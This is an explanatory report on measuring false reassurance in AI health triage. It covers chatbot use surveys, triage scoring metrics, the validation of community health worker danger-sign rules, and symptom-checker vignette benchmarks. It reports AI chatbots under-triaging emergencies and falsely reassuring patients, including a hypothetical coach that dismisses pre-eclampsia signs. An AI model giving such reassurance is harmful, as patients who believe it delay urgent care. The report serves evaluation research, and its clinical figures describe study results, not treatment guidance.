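# Measuring the harm of false reassurance in AI health triage for underserved patients

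## What false reassurance is and how referral advice is scored

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it at hospital doors and over the telephone, and community health workers do it in villages far from any hospital. AI chatbots and health coaches now do it too, whenever they indicate to a person describing a symptom whether it can wait. They can make the mistake of sending someone to a clinic who doesn't need to go, or of leading someone who needs care to believe that waiting or staying home is safe. The second mistake is called false reassurance.

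More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing a symptom and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A March poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% had used AI for that decision in the past year. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

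### Coaching and symptom checking

Suppose a woman who is eight months pregnant asks a health coaching app for evening snacks that will not give her heartburn. She adds that she has had a bad headache since yesterday and keeps seeing spots, which she thinks is probably because of the heat. The app suggests yoghurt and bananas, recommends more water, and says that headaches are common in hot weather and usually pass with rest.

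The snack advice is fine, but a severe headache with disturbed vision late in pregnancy can mean pre-eclampsia, a blood pressure disorder that can progress to seizures and kill both mother and baby. She should be on her way to a hospital. Her headache and spots are a danger sign, meaning a symptom or finding that on its own requires referral under a health worker's protocol.

A symptom checker would have had an easier job, because people open one to find out how serious a symptom is. They enter the symptom, answer questions, and get a recommendation. The pregnant woman asked about snacks, so before the coach can judge how urgent her headache is, it has to recognize that she needs triage, leave the subject she raised, and find out more about the headache.

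Many health conversations start the way hers did. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a late-2025 Gallup survey in which 59% of recent users had asked AI about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms. OpenAI reports that when it tested a separate health area in ChatGPT, people with access to it still had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the product, for instance while planning meals.

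Two papers describe the skill a coach needs here. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues, 2026) covers patients' questions that rest on a false assumption, like the woman's remark about the heat. A safe reply has to correct the assumption and then address the patient's actual situation. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) counts missing history-taking as a separate category of error. In one example, a parent mentions that a child passed out during a sporting event, and the reply includes no questions about a possible cardiac cause.

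A test can easily fail to measure whether a model raises urgency without being asked. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 914 cases to test whether language models recognise how urgent a problem is. Some of the cases are vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. The researchers added a short prompt about urgency to these vignettes before collecting the model's free reply. This is a reasonable way to examine a symptom checker, but it cannot show whether a coach would have raised the matter unasked.

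### From wrong advice to harm

Wrong advice harms patients only through what they do next. The coach gives the advice, the woman believes it and so delays care, and the delay leaves her worse off than prompt care would have. This sequence can stop at any step. For example, her sister may drive her to the hospital anyway, or the heat may have caused her headache.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often people believe AI health advice and delay care because of it. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trust it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Raynes and Maese used a question that allowed a neutral answer and found much less trust, with 33% trusting the information, 34% distrusting it and only 4% trusting it strongly. Even so, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30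 days, which projects to about 14 million American adults. That 14% includes people who sensibly stayed home with a cold as well as anyone who stayed home with a heart attack, and nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were needed.

Evidence about outcomes is even thinner. Draelos and colleagues mention a news report of an elderly man whose care was delayed because ChatGPT had falsely reassured him. The man had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. The researchers suspect that such cases are underreported because hardly anyone checks the chat history of a patient who has just been harmed.

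Vignette tests measure only the advice, because they involve no patients who could believe it or wait. Draelos and colleagues reflect this limit by defining an unsafe reply as one that could harm a patient who acted on it. The rate of wrong advice is therefore not the rate of harm, which could even be higher, since people can misread good advice.

Wrong replies also differ in how easily a patient can recover from them. One coach might advise the pregnant woman to rest tonight and see her midwife this week, but to go to hospital at once if the headache gets worse or her belly starts to hurt. Another might blame her symptoms on the heat and tell her not to worry. Both advise too little care, so a scorer who looks only at the level of care will mark them much the same. But the warning gives her a reason to seek care if she gets worse, while outright reassurance may lead her to explain away new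 pain.

Warnings can earn too much credit. If the warning lists "seeing spots", which she already has, the reply advises her both to stay and to go. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, treats such mixed signals as a separate problem. The position of a warning also matters. Linzmayer and colleagues found that in emergencies, models commonly open with a softer recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and list the reasons to go to an emergency department only later. An evaluator who credits warnings should therefore check that they are specific, that they come early enough to be read, and that the patient does not already have the signs they list.

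Replies that ignore a symptom are also hard to score. A coach that supplies the snacks and ignores the woman's headache has recommended no level of care, but she will stay home, so it makes sense to score the reply as advice to stay home.

### Levels of care, the two errors and case mix

A simple scale for scoring referral advice has three levels of care: emergency care now, a clinician soon, and self-care at home. Linzmayer and colleagues use four, splitting "a clinician soon" into within 24–48 hours and within weeks. They took their scale from a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. The chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies in that test, according to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*.

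Each test case comes with a reference answer, the level of care that the evaluators treat as correct. Advice to seek a lower level than the reference answer is under-triage, and advice to seek a higher one is over-triage. Under-triage by two or more levels, such as self-care for an emergency, is severe. Take an imaginary coach and 100 vignettes:

| Reference answer | Advice: emergency care now | Advice: a clinician soon | Advice: self-care | Cases |
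|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care now | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| A clinician soon | 4 | 32 | 4 | 40 |
| Self-care | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The coach gets 74 cases right. It under-triages 12 (6 + 2 + 4), two of them severely, and over-triages 14 (4 + 10).

Sensitivity is the share of people needing referral whom the system refers. If referral means any advice to see a clinician or go to hospital, 60 people need it and 54 get it, so sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people not needing referral whom the system does not refer, here 30 of 40, or 75%.

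The 90% overstates the coach's performance because it counts as successes the six people with emergencies who were told to see a clinician soon. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses a stricter measure, emergency sensitivity, which counts only the emergencies that received emergency advice. Since no level lies above emergency care, an emergency can only be triaged correctly or too low, so emergency sensitivity and emergency under-triage always add up to 100%. For the imaginary coach they are 60% and 40%. Two evaluators could correctly report the coach's sensitivity as 90% and 60%, so the figure means little unless they say what counts as referral.

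Case mix is the proportion of emergencies, non-urgent problems and self-care problems among the cases or users. Emergencies usually make up a far larger share of test cases than of ordinary use. Suppose the same coach, with the same error rates in each row, serves 1,000 users, of whom 10 have emergencies, 190 need a clinician soon and 800 need only self-care. Accuracy rises only from 74% to 75.8%, but under-triage falls from 12% of cases to 2.3% and over-triage rises from 14% to 21.9%. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 75%. In the test, 54 of the 64 people the coach referred needed to go, but among the 1,000 users only 180 of 380 did, so more than half of the journeys were unnecessary.

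The AcuityBench benchmark is also weighted toward emergencies, which make up 262 of its 527 cases with a single clear answer. Average accuracy was 79.4% on the source where about three-quarters of the clear cases are emergencies, and 61.1% on messages patients posted to Reddit. Linzmayer and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the mix of cases, because models make the fewest errors on emergencies.

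Overall accuracy also conceals which way a system errs. When Linzmayer and colleagues asked models to pick a level outright, two models from 2025 came out almost level:

| Model | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged more than six times as often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged more than three times as often. Averaging signed errors can also hide under-triage, because an emergency sent home cancels out a cold sent to hospital. The psychiatric study guards against this by reporting both the signed and the absolute error.

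The size of an error should also be measured separately. *ELICITED* (2026) uses the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level hospital scale on which 1 is the most urgent. It reports the share of cases under-triaged by at least r levels, U(r) = Pr(ŷ − y ≥ r), where ŷ is the model's level and y the recorded one. The ranking of models changes as r rises, so the model that under-triages most often is not always the one that most often makes large errors. Definitions of a "severe" error also vary. In *ELICITED*, it means predicting level 4 or 5 for a patient recorded at 1 or 2, which excludes rating a level 1 patient as level 3. On a three-level scale, only advising self-care for an emergency can count as severe.

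### Underserved patients

Underserved patients are people who have trouble getting care because of money, distance, insurance, language or a shortage of staff. In the United States, they do not use AI health advice more than others do. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, against 48% of upper-income adults, while KFF found that monthly use was about three in ten across income groups. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF data showing higher use among the uninsured (40%, against 31% of the insured), but most of that gap seems to come from mental health questions, since KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health.

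The larger difference is in what the advice replaces. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. These users may also be more likely to believe what they read, as NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

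The survey figures are weakest in their coverage of languages. KFF interviewed 75 of the 1,343 respondents to its March poll in Spanish and the rest in English, and Pew's estimates for Asian Americans cover only English speakers. These surveys therefore miss people who are underserved because they speak neither English nor Spanish.

Poor access makes both errors worse. Suppose the pregnant woman lives two hours by bad road from the nearest hospital. If the coach wrongly reassures her and she has a seizure at midnight, she cannot make up the lost time as someone across town from a hospital could. But if her headache did come from the heat, an unnecessary referral means losing a day's wages, paying a fare she may have to borrow and perhaps getting a bill. The usual advice to err on the side of caution assumes that unnecessary referrals do little harm, which is not true for her. An evaluator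 therefore has to decide how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency, a number known as the cost ratio. Distance or poverty may not increase both harms in the same proportion, so knowing that a population is underserved does not by itself settle whether a system should refer its members more readily or less.

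## How the referral rules of community health workers were validated

Health programmes in poor countries were training community health workers to give referral advice long before chatbots existed. These workers are usually local residents with a few days or weeks of medical instruction. They visit homes, check babies against a list of danger signs and tell mothers whether to go to hospital. The hospital may be hours away, and the worker has no doctor to ask. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how good this advice is, mostly for infants under two months old, whose serious infections are hard to recognise even in well-equipped hospitals.

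A community health worker can wrongly reassure a mother because the worker's list omits the sign the baby has, or because the worker makes a mistake in using it, such as miscounting the baby's breaths. The first problem calls for a better list and the second for training, so researchers test the rule and its use separately. To validate a rule, they record each infant's signs, work out what the rule would advise, and compare that with the best diagnosis they can get. To validate its use, they send a health worker and then a doctor to the same infant with the same list and see whether the two agree. Both designs produce a sensitivity and a specificity, but the second measures only agreement with the doctor, so a worker could agree every time while using a list that misses half of all sick infants.

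### Choosing the danger signs

Lee, Chandran and colleagues (2014), in *Treatment of Infections in Young Infants in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, reviewed the studies behind the danger signs for young infants. The WHO Young Infants Study ran from 1990 to 1993 in Ethiopia, the Gambia, Papua New Guinea and the Philippines. A paediatrician or study nurse checked 3,303 infants under two months for 14 signs, and the researchers separately determined which infants had severe disease, defined as sepsis, meningitis, low blood oxygen or pneumonia visible on an X-ray. A rule of referring any infant with at least one sign had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 54%.

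At those percentages, the rule would have referred about 625 of the 718 infants with severe disease and missed about 93. It would also have referred about 1,190 of the 2,585 infants without severe disease, so roughly two in three referrals would have been for infants who did not have it.

When a rule refers infants who have any one of the listed signs, adding a sign can only increase the number of sick infants it catches and the number of others it sends to hospital. Removing a sign can only reduce both. The choice of how many signs to include therefore depends on whether missed illness or unnecessary referral is more tolerable.

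The Young Infants Clinical Signs Study enrolled 8,889 sick infants whose families had brought them to health facilities in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ghana, India, Pakistan and South Africa. A trained health worker recorded 31 symptoms and signs for each infant. An expert paediatrician independently judged whether each infant had a severe illness that needed hospital admission, and found that 1,132 did.

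In the first week of life, 12 of the 31 signs predicted severe illness. Referring any infant with at least one of the 12 gave a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 74%. The researchers then cut the list to seven, chosen mainly by how common each sign was: difficulty feeding, convulsions, movement only when stimulated, 60 or more breaths a minute, severe chest indrawing, a temperature of 37.5°C or more, and a temperature below 35.5°C. Sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity rose to 75%.

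Among 1,000 newborns brought to a clinic, 100 of them severely ill, the 12-sign rule would miss 13 of the severely ill and refer 234 of the others. The seven-sign rule would miss 15 and refer 225 of the others. The shorter list therefore misses two more severely ill newborns but spares nine families an unnecessary trip. Both differences are small, and the larger gain was probably simplicity, since a worker has five fewer signs to learn and check. For infants aged 7 to 59 days, the same seven signs had a sensitivity of only 74%, so about one severely ill infant in four had none of them.

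One of the deleted signs was cyanosis, a blue tinge to the skin associated with nearly 14 times the odds of severe illness. It was too rare to affect the overall figures much. But a baby with cyanosis still needs a hospital, so a worker would be wrong to treat the seven signs as a complete list of reasons to worry.

The rise in specificity from 54% in the WHO study to 75% here may not be due to the shorter list, because the two studies used different reference answers. A paediatrician's judgement that an infant needs admission covers any severe illness, whereas the WHO study looked for particular diseases. Lee and colleagues found that specificity varied with the reference answer. The pooled figure was 62.3% in six studies where the doctor's diagnosis drew on laboratory tests or X-rays, and 83.5% in five studies that relied on the doctor's clinical judgement alone. This is probably because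 a doctor without tests relies on the same signs that the rule uses. If a healthy baby's fast breathing triggers the rule and also leads the doctor to suspect pneumonia, the false alarm counts as a correct referral.

The pooled figures probably also overstate how well the rules perform. Where researchers had tried several versions of a rule, Lee and colleagues used the version those researchers preferred, which was typically the most sensitive. They also rated eight of their 14 studies as having a high risk of bias in how patients were selected, often because the infants' parents had already decided to seek care. A worker on a routine home visit sees mostly healthy babies. Fung, Farmer and Borkhoff, in *Young Infants Clinical Signs Study 8-sign Algorithm for Identification of Sick Infants*, examined the version of the rule adapted for home visits and noted that the rule had been developed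 for health facilities. They called for further checks on its accuracy, and nobody had assessed whether two community health workers using it would agree.

### The 1997 trials in older children

Danger signs for older children come from the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a set of flow charts that the World Health Organization and UNICEF drafted in the 1990s for health workers with limited training. The worker checks for general danger signs and for main symptoms such as cough, diarrhoea and fever, then places the child in one or more categories, some of which call for urgent referral. Three trials of the draft appeared in 1997.

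*Evaluation of an algorithm for integrated management of childhood illness* (Perkins, Zucker and colleagues, 1997) compared a minimally trained health worker using the charts with a paediatrician who had laboratory and X-ray support, in 1,795 children aged between two months and five years in western Kenya. The health worker identified the need for referral with a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 94%, missing more than half of the children who needed referral in the paediatrician's view. The charts also led to over-treatment for malaria, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, which means that every child without malaria was classified as having it.

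A smaller Gambian trial, *Evaluation of an algorithm for the integrated management of childhood illness* (Weber, Mulholland and colleagues, 1997), had a trained field worker assess 440 children before a paediatrician did. The charts recommended admission for only 45% of the children whom the paediatrician admitted. They also had no section for skin rashes, the complaint of 21% of the children.

*The Integrated Management of Childhood Illness in Western Uganda* (Kolstad et al., 1997) tested the charts on 1,226 children. A medical assistant applied the charts, and a medical officer provided the reference diagnosis. Of the children, 8% had a general danger sign, but 16% were classified as needing urgent referral. A worker who checked only the danger signs would have missed at least half of the urgent referrals.

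In each trial one person applied the charts and a more qualified person supplied the right answer, so a child could be missed because of a gap in the charts or a mistake by the person using them. The 42% in Kenya does not separate these two causes. Perkins and colleagues treated their trial as a validation of the charts and advised separate monitoring of health workers early in their training.

Later research added little evidence for the referral criteria. While designing a smartphone version of the charts, Rambaud-Althaus, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission*, looked for the research behind the criteria and found very few studies. One from Kenya found that the danger signs had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 79% for hospital referral. One from Bangladesh found 86% and 64%. The 40-point gap in sensitivity for the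 same criteria suggests that the result depends heavily on which children come to a clinic and which ones its doctors refer. Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues still kept every criterion, and added cyanosis and jaundice, to avoid missing severe cases.

### Whether workers apply the rule correctly

Kelly et al. (2001), in *Community Health Worker Performance in the Management of Multiple Childhood Illnesses*, tested volunteers in Siaya, the Kenyan district where Perkins and colleagues had worked. The charity CARE had given the volunteers three weeks of training in a simplified version of the childhood illness charts. In each of three rounds, between 100 and 114 of them came to the district hospital and were observed managing sick children. An expert clinician then examined each child again, and a computer program applied the guidelines to the clinician's findings to produce the reference answer.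 The study therefore did not test the guidelines themselves, because a volunteer lost no marks for following them when they were wrong about a child.

The volunteers identified very severe disease, which mostly meant that the child had a danger sign, in 28 of 43 cases in the first round (65%), 27 of 43 in the second (63%) and 57% of 71 in the third. There were fewer children than cases, because the hospital had few inpatients and several volunteers often saw the same child.

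Kelly et al. also identified the steps at which the volunteers made errors. In the third round, volunteers recognised at least one sign of severe illness in only 55% of the children who had one. When their own findings pointed to a severe illness, they classified it correctly about 80% of the time, and they referred 83% of the children they classified as severely ill. Most of the missed children were missed because volunteers didn't notice a sign, but some were missed at each later step, including some whom volunteers correctly judged to be very ill but did not refer.

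Kelly et al. blamed the lack of clinical supervision and the complexity of the guidelines, which ran to six pages and included up to 21 assessment tasks per child. The supervisors did little better than the volunteers, scoring 65% on recognising danger signs.

Results from Bangladesh were much better. In *Community-based Validation of Assessment of Newborn Illnesses by trained Community Health Workers*, Baqui, Arifeen and colleagues tested 41 female community health workers who had completed at least tenth grade and six weeks of training. The workers visited newborns at home in Sylhet district and checked them for 20 signs, eight of which indicated very severe disease. Within three to six hours, a physician examined 288 of the same newborns using the same list. The workers did not know which newborns the physician would examine and were not present at the examinations. They identified 67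 of the 74 newborns with very severe disease (91% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 214 (95% specificity).

The physicians used the same list as the workers, so these figures don't measure whether the list picks out sick newborns. The rarest signs were also almost untested, since the physicians found no unconscious babies and only one with severe chest indrawing, which the worker had missed. The physicians' examinations were not always fully blind, because some took place at the hospital after a successful referral, where the physician could guess what the worker had decided.

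The sample was also much sicker than the wider trial population, with very severe disease in 26% of newborns rather than 5.6%. Baqui and colleagues chose about as many sick newborns as well ones, because a random sample of 288 would have contained too few severe cases to estimate sensitivity. Workers flagged 77 newborns in the sample, of whom 67 (87%) truly had very severe disease. The researchers applied their accuracy figures to the real proportions and calculated that this would fall to only 51% in routine use. They said they preferred this over-referral to missed cases, given how many newborns die in Bangladesh.

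In *Evaluation of community health worker's performance at home-based newborn assessment*, Jahan, Foote and colleagues (2022) trained ten women in rural Bangladesh for five days and gave them a tablet app that led them through ten danger signs and prompted a referral if one was present. A physician repeated 148 of the assessments within four hours. The women's referral decisions had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 96.2%.

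The 93.3% is 14 out of 15. One more miss would have lowered it to 87%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to almost 100%. The physician chose households by convenience, so the sample may not represent the homes the women visited. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the app may have made up for the short training, but every worker had the app, so the study cannot show how the same women would have done with a paper list. One recorded false alarm was a cold baby whose mother had warmed it on the worker's advice, so its temperature was normal by the time the physician arrived.

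| Study | What it tested | Reference answer | Sick cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Young Infants Study | 14 signs | Severe disease, with tests | 718 | 87% | 54% |
| Young Infants Clinical Signs Study, age 0–6 days | 7 signs | Paediatrician | 1,132 in both age groups | 85% | 75% |
| The same, age 7–59 days | 7 signs | Paediatrician | 1,132 in both age groups | 74% | 79% |
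| Kelly et al., third round | Workers | Expert's findings, same guidelines | 71 | 57% | not reported |
| Baqui and colleagues | Workers | Physician, same 20 signs | 74 | 91% | 95% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Workers with an app | Physician, same 10 signs | 15 | 93% | 96% |

Lee and colleagues pooled the evidence on community health workers and estimated a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 97.1% for very severe disease. These estimates come from only two studies, one by Baqui and colleagues and another from Mirzapur in Bangladesh, where workers found 8 of 11 severe cases. The two studies included 85 severely ill newborns in total, and the interval around the sensitivity is 72% to 100%. When possible very severe disease is included, the pooled sensitivity drops to 66.4%, with an interval of 26% to 100%.

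Staff at health facilities had a pooled sensitivity of 72.5% for severe illness, lower than that of village workers, and a specificity of 77.5%, from three studies with 1,187 severe cases. This does not show that village workers are better at recognising severe illness, because the doctors who checked the clinic staff were more likely to have laboratory tests, which made their diagnoses harder to match. Researchers also ran the Bangladeshi programmes with close, regular supervision. Lee and colleagues describe a government programme in Purulia, India, where observers on home visits found that workers completed the full assessment in only 32% of cases.

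The rule's errors and the worker's errors add up. Suppose that the seven-sign rule, applied perfectly, would catch 85 of 100 severely ill newborns, and that a worker notices the signs in 91% of those 85. She would refer about 77 of the 100. At the 57% measured in the third round in Siaya, she would refer about 48. The true figures would be a little higher, because she would also refer some sick newborns by mistake, for signs they do not have. Quoting the 91% as the share of sick newborns whom a programme finds leaves out those whom the rule misses.

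### Testing the signs against deaths and admissions

Families want to know whether the child will be all right at home, and a doctor's opinion is a proxy for that outcome. Two large studies compared danger signs with deaths.

*Clinical signs of possible serious infection and associated mortality among young infants* (Nisar, Tshefu and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,046 infants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Nigeria for 15 days after a nurse found at least one sign of possible serious infection. *Association of clinical signs of possible serious bacterial infections* (Darmstadt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used signs that community health workers found during 522,309 home visits to 63,017 infants in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Its hazard ratios show how many times higher the death rate was in the week after a worker found a sign than at times when she had found none.

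| Sign, found alone | Deaths among African infants with the sign | Hazard ratio in South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0.2% (age 7–59 days), 2.0% (age 0–6 days) | 5.5 |
| Fever | 0.8% | 5.8 |
| Severe chest indrawing | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| Convulsions | 11.3% | 6.7 |
| Low temperature | 11.0% | 31.4 |
| Poor feeding | 4.0% (feeding badly), 22.9% (unable to feed) | 31.9 |
| Little or no movement | 3.2% (only when stimulated), 25.0% (none) | 73.0 |

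Every sign was associated with a higher risk of death in South Asia, which is good evidence that the list contains the right kinds of signs. But the rule treats nearly all of them as equal reasons to refer, even though the risk differs greatly between signs. In the African data, an infant with a low temperature was more than ten times as likely to die as one with a fever. The studies disagree about convulsions, and Darmstadt and colleagues, whose workers relied partly on parents' reports, think the sign needs a more standard definition.

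These differences change how to interpret the sensitivities in the previous studies. Every missed infant has equal weight in sensitivity, so it depends mostly on how well workers spot the common signs. Fast breathing was the most common sign in the sample of Baqui and colleagues, and their workers spotted it in 35 of 40 cases. In the study by Jahan and colleagues, sensitivity was lowest for low temperature, at 50%, based on one or two babies. A worker could therefore have high overall sensitivity while being poor at spotting the signs that most often precede a death.

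All the infants in the African study had been identified as ill, and most of those whose families declined the hospital received antibiotics at a local clinic instead. The 0.8% death rate among infants with fever is therefore the rate with treatment, and it does not show that a feverish newborn can safely stay at home without it. Infants treated as outpatients often had lower death rates than those treated in hospital, but this does not show that clinics did better. Families chose where to go, and the sickest infants may have gone to hospital.

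Darmstadt and colleagues found that 995 of the 1,635 infants who died (61%) had no recorded sign in the week before death. The workers did not necessarily make a mistake in these cases, because the deaths were from all causes, including ones that the signs were never meant to detect, and a healthy baby can become fatally ill within days. The death rate was about 0.3 per 1,000 infant-days without a recorded sign in the past week, against about 13.5 in the week after a worker had found one. Most deaths still occurred without a recorded sign because there were far more of those infant-days. So a visit with no signs justified telling a mother that her baby looked well that day, but it was a poor basis for telling her not to worry until the next visit.

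For older children, the referral rules have been compared with admission, and the result looks worse. Ebbs, Denish and colleagues (2025), in *Community health workers identify children requiring health center admission in Northern Uganda*, had village health workers assess 636 children under five and refer all of them to a health centre. This is a strong design because children without danger signs also got a second assessment. The health centre kept 442 of the children for more than 24 hours. The village health workers had found at least one danger sign in 62 of those 442 (14%) and in 10 of the 194 who went home (5%).

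The danger signs had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.55. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen admitted child as riskier than a randomly chosen child who went home, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In about 13% of such pairs, only the admitted child had a danger sign. In about 82%, the two children were tied, nearly always because neither had a sign. Adding 13% to half of 82% gives 54%, close to the published figure. For a yes-or-no test, the AUC also equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity, here 14% and 95%.

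The health centre admitted 86% of the children who had a danger sign and 67% of those who had none. Most of the children it admitted had no danger sign. Heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and age together predicted admission better than the danger signs did, with an AUC of 0.66, and adding the danger signs raised the AUC to 0.69.

The study's weak point is its use of admission as the outcome. The health centre admitted 69% of the children who arrived, and many of them may have needed only a day of treatment, so admission is a loose measure of danger. Danger signs are meant to find children who might die. In the Kenyan study that Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues cite, the referral criteria had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 44% for death among children already admitted. A rule that finds most of the children who may die can still be poor at finding those who need a clinician,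 so an evaluator has to decide which group the rule is meant to find before choosing what to compare it with.

### What an evaluation of an AI coach can copy

The studies tested the rules on real patients, and the better ones included healthy people. An evaluator of a health coach could likewise sample real conversations, including those about snacks and sleep, because measuring how often the coach refers people unnecessarily requires users who do not need care. Since few of these conversations will involve emergencies, the evaluator could add extra emergency conversations and then correct for the true case mix, as Baqui and colleagues did with sick newborns.

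An evaluation of the coach could also copy the use of a second assessor who does not know the first answer. A nurse could telephone a sample of users within a few hours, take her own history and decide on a level of care before she sees the coach's advice. The delay has to be short, and she should ask what the user has done since, because the symptoms may have changed. If the coach suggested paracetamol and the fever has gone, she will face the same problem as the physician who found the warmed-up baby. She must also be free to send someone to hospital, as the physician in Jahan's study was free to overrule the workers. This protects the user, but nobody then learns what would have happened if the user had relied on the coach.

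Testing the rule separately from its user takes more work with an AI system, because often nobody has written the rule down. Developers could state which symptoms should trigger which level of care, and clinicians could check that list against patients' eventual diagnoses. The evaluator could then test whether the coach follows the list, and at which step it fails, as Kelly et al. did with the volunteers. The pregnant woman who asked about snacks mentioned her headache and the spots before her eyes without being asked, so a coach that reassured her had the facts and misjudged them. If she had mentioned only the headache, the evaluator would have needed to check whether the coach asked about her vision. These failures need different fixes, but a single score for the final advice does not distinguish them.

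The accuracy figures do not carry over to a chatbot. A parent can report two of the seven newborn signs, difficulty feeding and convulsions, from memory, but the other five require a thermometer, a breath count or a trained person to look at the baby. Even the volunteers in Siaya, who had been taught to count breaths, recognised fast breathing in only 41% to 66% of the children who had it. A chatbot that asks a father whether his daughter is breathing fast relies on a kind of observation that these studies did not test.

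Agreement with a physician also does not prove that a referral rule improves health. The physician may be wrong or miss the same illnesses as the rule, and the family may never reach the hospital, as happened with two-thirds of the severely ill newborns in the Sylhet trial. Baqui and colleagues validated their rule within that randomised trial, but the evidence of benefit came from comparing whole communities. Newborn deaths fell by 34% in the areas with home visits. Workers there also taught mothers about newborn care before and after the birth, and gave antibiotic injections at home to severely ill babies whose families could not travel. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the reduction came from referring the right babies, and a chatbot that matched the workers' referrals would not provide the injections.

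## Choosing test cases and deciding the right answer

Researchers tested community health workers on real infants, with a physician who could examine the same child a few hours later. Most tests of symptom checkers and chatbots instead use vignettes of imaginary patients. Evaluators who use vignettes have to decide where the cases come from, which clinicians determine the right level of care for each one, and what to do when those clinicians disagree. Ten years of symptom checker studies have shown that these decisions can change a score as much as replacing one product with another.

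### The 45 vignettes

The usual method dates from 2015, when Semigran, Linder and colleagues audited 23 symptom checkers for the *BMJ*. They drew 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical resources. Fifteen described emergencies, 15 described problems that needed a clinician but could wait, and 15 described problems that patients could treat at home. A researcher typed the vignettes into the checkers, and the team counted how often the advice matched the reference answer. According to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 systematic review, the triage advice was right 57% of the time, with checkers ranging from 33% to 78%. A 2022 review, *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reports that the advice in the audit was right 80% of the time for emergencies and 55% of the time for problems that could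 wait.

Many later researchers reused these vignettes. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of how well these apps, models and laypeople judge the level of care a patient needs. Ten of the studies used the 45 vignettes or a set built from them.

Reusing the same vignettes makes it possible to compare results over time. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) tested 22 checkers on the 45 vignettes in 2020 and found a median accuracy of 55.8%, close to the 59.1% of 2015. But the errors had shifted toward under-triage. Among checkers able to recommend self-care, the number of over-triage errors for every under-triage error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The share of emergencies under-triaged rose from 21% to more than 40%. Only eight checkers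 were in both samples, so much of the change may come from new products entering the market.

Reusing vignettes also made it possible to compare the checkers with people. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults without medical training judged the same vignettes correctly 60.9% of the time, against 58% for 15 checkers. Most participants beat all but five of the checkers. An evaluator who reports only that a coach is 60% accurate omits that its users might do as well without it.

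The vignettes have serious weaknesses. Clinicians wrote most of them after the diagnosis was known, so they are tidier than what a worried person would type. Linzmayer and colleagues, who included them in AcuityBench, found that 13 of the 45 mentioned a place of care, for example "presents to the emergency room". Because this partly reveals the right answer, they replaced it with neutral wording. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, add that some vignettes describe problems for which hardly anyone would consult a checker, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which people recognise after the first bout.

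It is also unclear who decided the right answers. Kopka and Feufel write that two physicians independently rated each of the 45 cases and then discussed their disagreements, but a year earlier Kopka and colleagues had found no information on how the levels of care were set. Most of the later studies reused the answers along with the vignettes, so any mistakes in the answers carried over.

### Why scores run from 11.5% to 90.0%

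Kopka and colleagues' overall accuracy ranges for symptom checkers and language models cover individual products, while their range for laypeople covers only group averages, which is one reason it is narrow.

| | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, lowest to highest | 11.5–90.0% | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% |
| Emergencies, average | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
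| Non-emergencies, average | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
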